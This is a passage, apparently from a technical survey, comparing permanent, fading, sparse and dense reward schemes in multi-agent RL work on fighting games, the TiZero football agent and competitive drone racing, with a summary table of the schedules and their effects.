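The aggressive agent lost 0.8 points for ten seconds of waiting, about as much as for losing 8% of its health. With a discount factor of 0.995, the time penalty could total at most 1.6 points, compared with 10 for a win. Yet the aggressive agent's matches were 27% shorter than the balanced agent's, and nearly all of the defensive agent's matches ran to the time limit.

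The styles differed much less in strength. Over 1,000 games each against a baseline agent without style rewards, the aggressive agent won 59.5%, the balanced one 63.8% and the defensive one 63.2%. Those wins are not evidence that style rewards make an agent stronger, because the styled agents also trained against one another's past versions, while the baseline trained only against its own. When Oh and colleagues gave each style a separate pool of opponents, the average win rate against unfamiliar styles fell from 73.6% to 64.4%.

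The aggressive agent was the weakest of the three against the baseline, but it won 11 of 12 games against professional players, while the balanced agent won 5 of 12 and the defensive one 5 of 10. In interviews, the players explained that people need breaks between exchanges and the aggressive agent did not allow any.

Oh and colleagues never removed the style rewards, so their experiment cannot show whether a style would survive without them. Match length is easy to measure, so they could have tested this by fading out the time penalty and the other style rewards and then continuing to train. Any difference in match length that remained would have been a lasting effect of the rewards.

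*FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark of two-player fighting games, also kept a dense reward. It adds up the damage an agent deals and receives, plus a bonus for winning, and users can change the weights to make an agent more or less aggressive. The reward is meant to always give a higher average to the agent that wins more often, but this requires a large enough bonus. Suppose a fighter wins 60% of its matches with 10 of 100 health points left and loses the other 40% without landing a hit. Its average damage difference is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34. A bonus of b for a win and −b for a loss adds 0.2b, so the better fighter gets the higher reward only if b is above 170.

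Football agents can also become strong while keeping their dense rewards. *TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) trained ten outfield players for full eleven-a-side matches in the simulator Google Research Football. Each goal was worth +1 to the scoring team and −1 to the other. The additional rewards were 0.0001 per step for having the ball, 0.05 for a successful pass before a goal, and −0.001 each for crowding together and leaving the pitch. Teammates shared all rewards equally, and whatever one team gained the other lost.

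These rewards differ widely in size. A match has 3,000 steps and the discount factor was 0.999, so a team that kept the ball for the whole match would collect a discounted total of about 0.095 points. A team that stayed bunched up and took the crowding penalty at every step would lose about 0.95, nearly the value of a goal. OpenAI had tried to prevent the same bunching with its lane assignments.

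TiZero started training with a curriculum as well as dense rewards. At the first of ten levels, the players began near the opponents' goal, and the opponents were slow and weak. Each time the players did well enough, they moved to a harder level, where they faced the version of themselves from the previous level. After the tenth level, they played against a growing pool of their past versions.

After 45 days of training, TiZero won 85% of its matches against a pool of rivals and its own past versions, while the next best system won 54%. TiZero made 19.2 passes and 1.3 assists a match, against 7.0 and 0.6 for that system. Lin and colleagues did not train a version without the passing reward, so its effect on these results is unknown. They tested their learning algorithm and their way of choosing opponents separately, in other games, and neither test varied the reward. The passing reward also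 never faded, so the passing could come from that reward, from the crowding penalty or from the fact that passing helps win matches.

### Racing drones

A drone race comes closer to a clean comparison of dense and sparse rewards. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained small quadcopters in simulation to fly through gates and then raced them in the real world. Racing drones usually learn from a progress reward,

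r = d(t − 1) − d(t),

where d is the distance to the next gate. Pasumarti and colleagues replaced it with +10 for passing a gate while in the lead, +5 for passing one otherwise and +50 for finishing a lap first, minus small penalties for sharp turns and crashes. They trained drones alone and in pairs with each kind of reward, and the paired drones with the progress reward also got a reward for overtaking.

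When flying alone without obstacles, the drones did better with the progress reward. On a figure-eight track, they averaged 4.76 seconds per lap, against 5.29 seconds with the sparse reward. When obstacles forced them to fly away from the next gate first, drones with the progress reward failed all 50 runs. With the sparse reward, they completed 98% of the runs on the figure-eight with obstacles, but none on a harder track.

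Pasumarti and colleagues blame the progress reward for discouraging detours. The problem is probably in the learning, because the first moves of a detour lose reward at once, and an agent that has not yet seen what lies behind the obstacle has no reason to accept the loss. This can stop the agent from finding the best route even though a detour barely changes the total reward, since a drone that flies one metre away from a gate loses a point and regains it when it comes back.

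In races between two drones, drones trained in pairs with the sparse reward won 91% of the time on average. That average includes the tracks with obstacles, where rivals trained with the progress reward could not finish a lap. Without obstacles, the sparse-reward drones beat drones trained alone with the progress reward in all 50 races on the figure-eight and in 42 of 50 on the harder track. They won 66% of races on the figure-eight against drones trained in pairs with the dense reward, the comparison that best isolates the effect of the reward.

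The drones also learned to block opponents and to slow down when they had nothing to gain, though no reward term described either behaviour. In one real race, a drone in the lead flew a wide line into a gate and forced its pursuer into the frame. In one race, a drone's top speed was 9.9 metres per second against an active opponent and 8.7 after the opponent had crashed.

The sparse reward still gave drones points for passing gates, even when they were behind. A drone that led for a whole lap of six gates earned 110 points, and one that trailed throughout earned 30, so even a certain loser had a reason to keep flying through gates. Pasumarti and colleagues did not phase out these points, and they did not test a reward for the race result alone or a progress reward that fades. Each matchup had only three real races. On the figure-eight track, the drones trained in pairs with the sparse reward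 had the same average win rate as those trained alone with the progress reward, partly because they tied all three races against a badly flying opponent that disrupted their flight.

### Schedules and effects side by side

| Game | Schedule | Comparison | Effect on the agents' play |
|---|---|---|---|
| microRTS tasks (Huang and Ontañón) | Helper's control fades to zero | True reward only; shaped reward throughout | Short guidance changed the order of building; long guidance kept the helper's order |
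| microRTS competition (Goodfriend) | Shaped reward fades by step 150 million | Copying a program, then result only | Same overall win rate; style not compared |
| Pommerman (Huynh and colleagues) | Weight follows performance | Straight-line fading | Straight-line agent got stuck before self-play |
| Blade & Soul (Oh and colleagues) | Permanent | Three sets of style rewards | Average match from 67 to 180 seconds |
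| Football (Lin and colleagues) | Permanent | Other systems only | More passing, cause unknown |
| Drone racing (Pasumarti and colleagues) | Permanent, sparse or dense | Both rewards, alone and in pairs | Sparse reward in pairs led to detours, blocking and more wins |

Researchers still use all the approaches in the table. The fighting agents in *CompetEvo* (2024) follow essentially the same timetable as the wrestlers. According to Goodfriend, the winners of a 2021 contest in Lux AI, another strategy game, used shaped rewards on a small map, then rewarded only wins and losses on larger ones. In October 2026, *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* noted that agents in microRTS often need a shaped reward to start learning.

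The newer alternatives also have requirements. Goodfriend's second agent needed strong programs to copy, and the drones needed gates close enough together to reach by trial and error. Where neither condition holds, a designer still has to write the early rewards and decide when to withdraw them. In most of these projects, designers made that decision by trial and error on a handful of runs.
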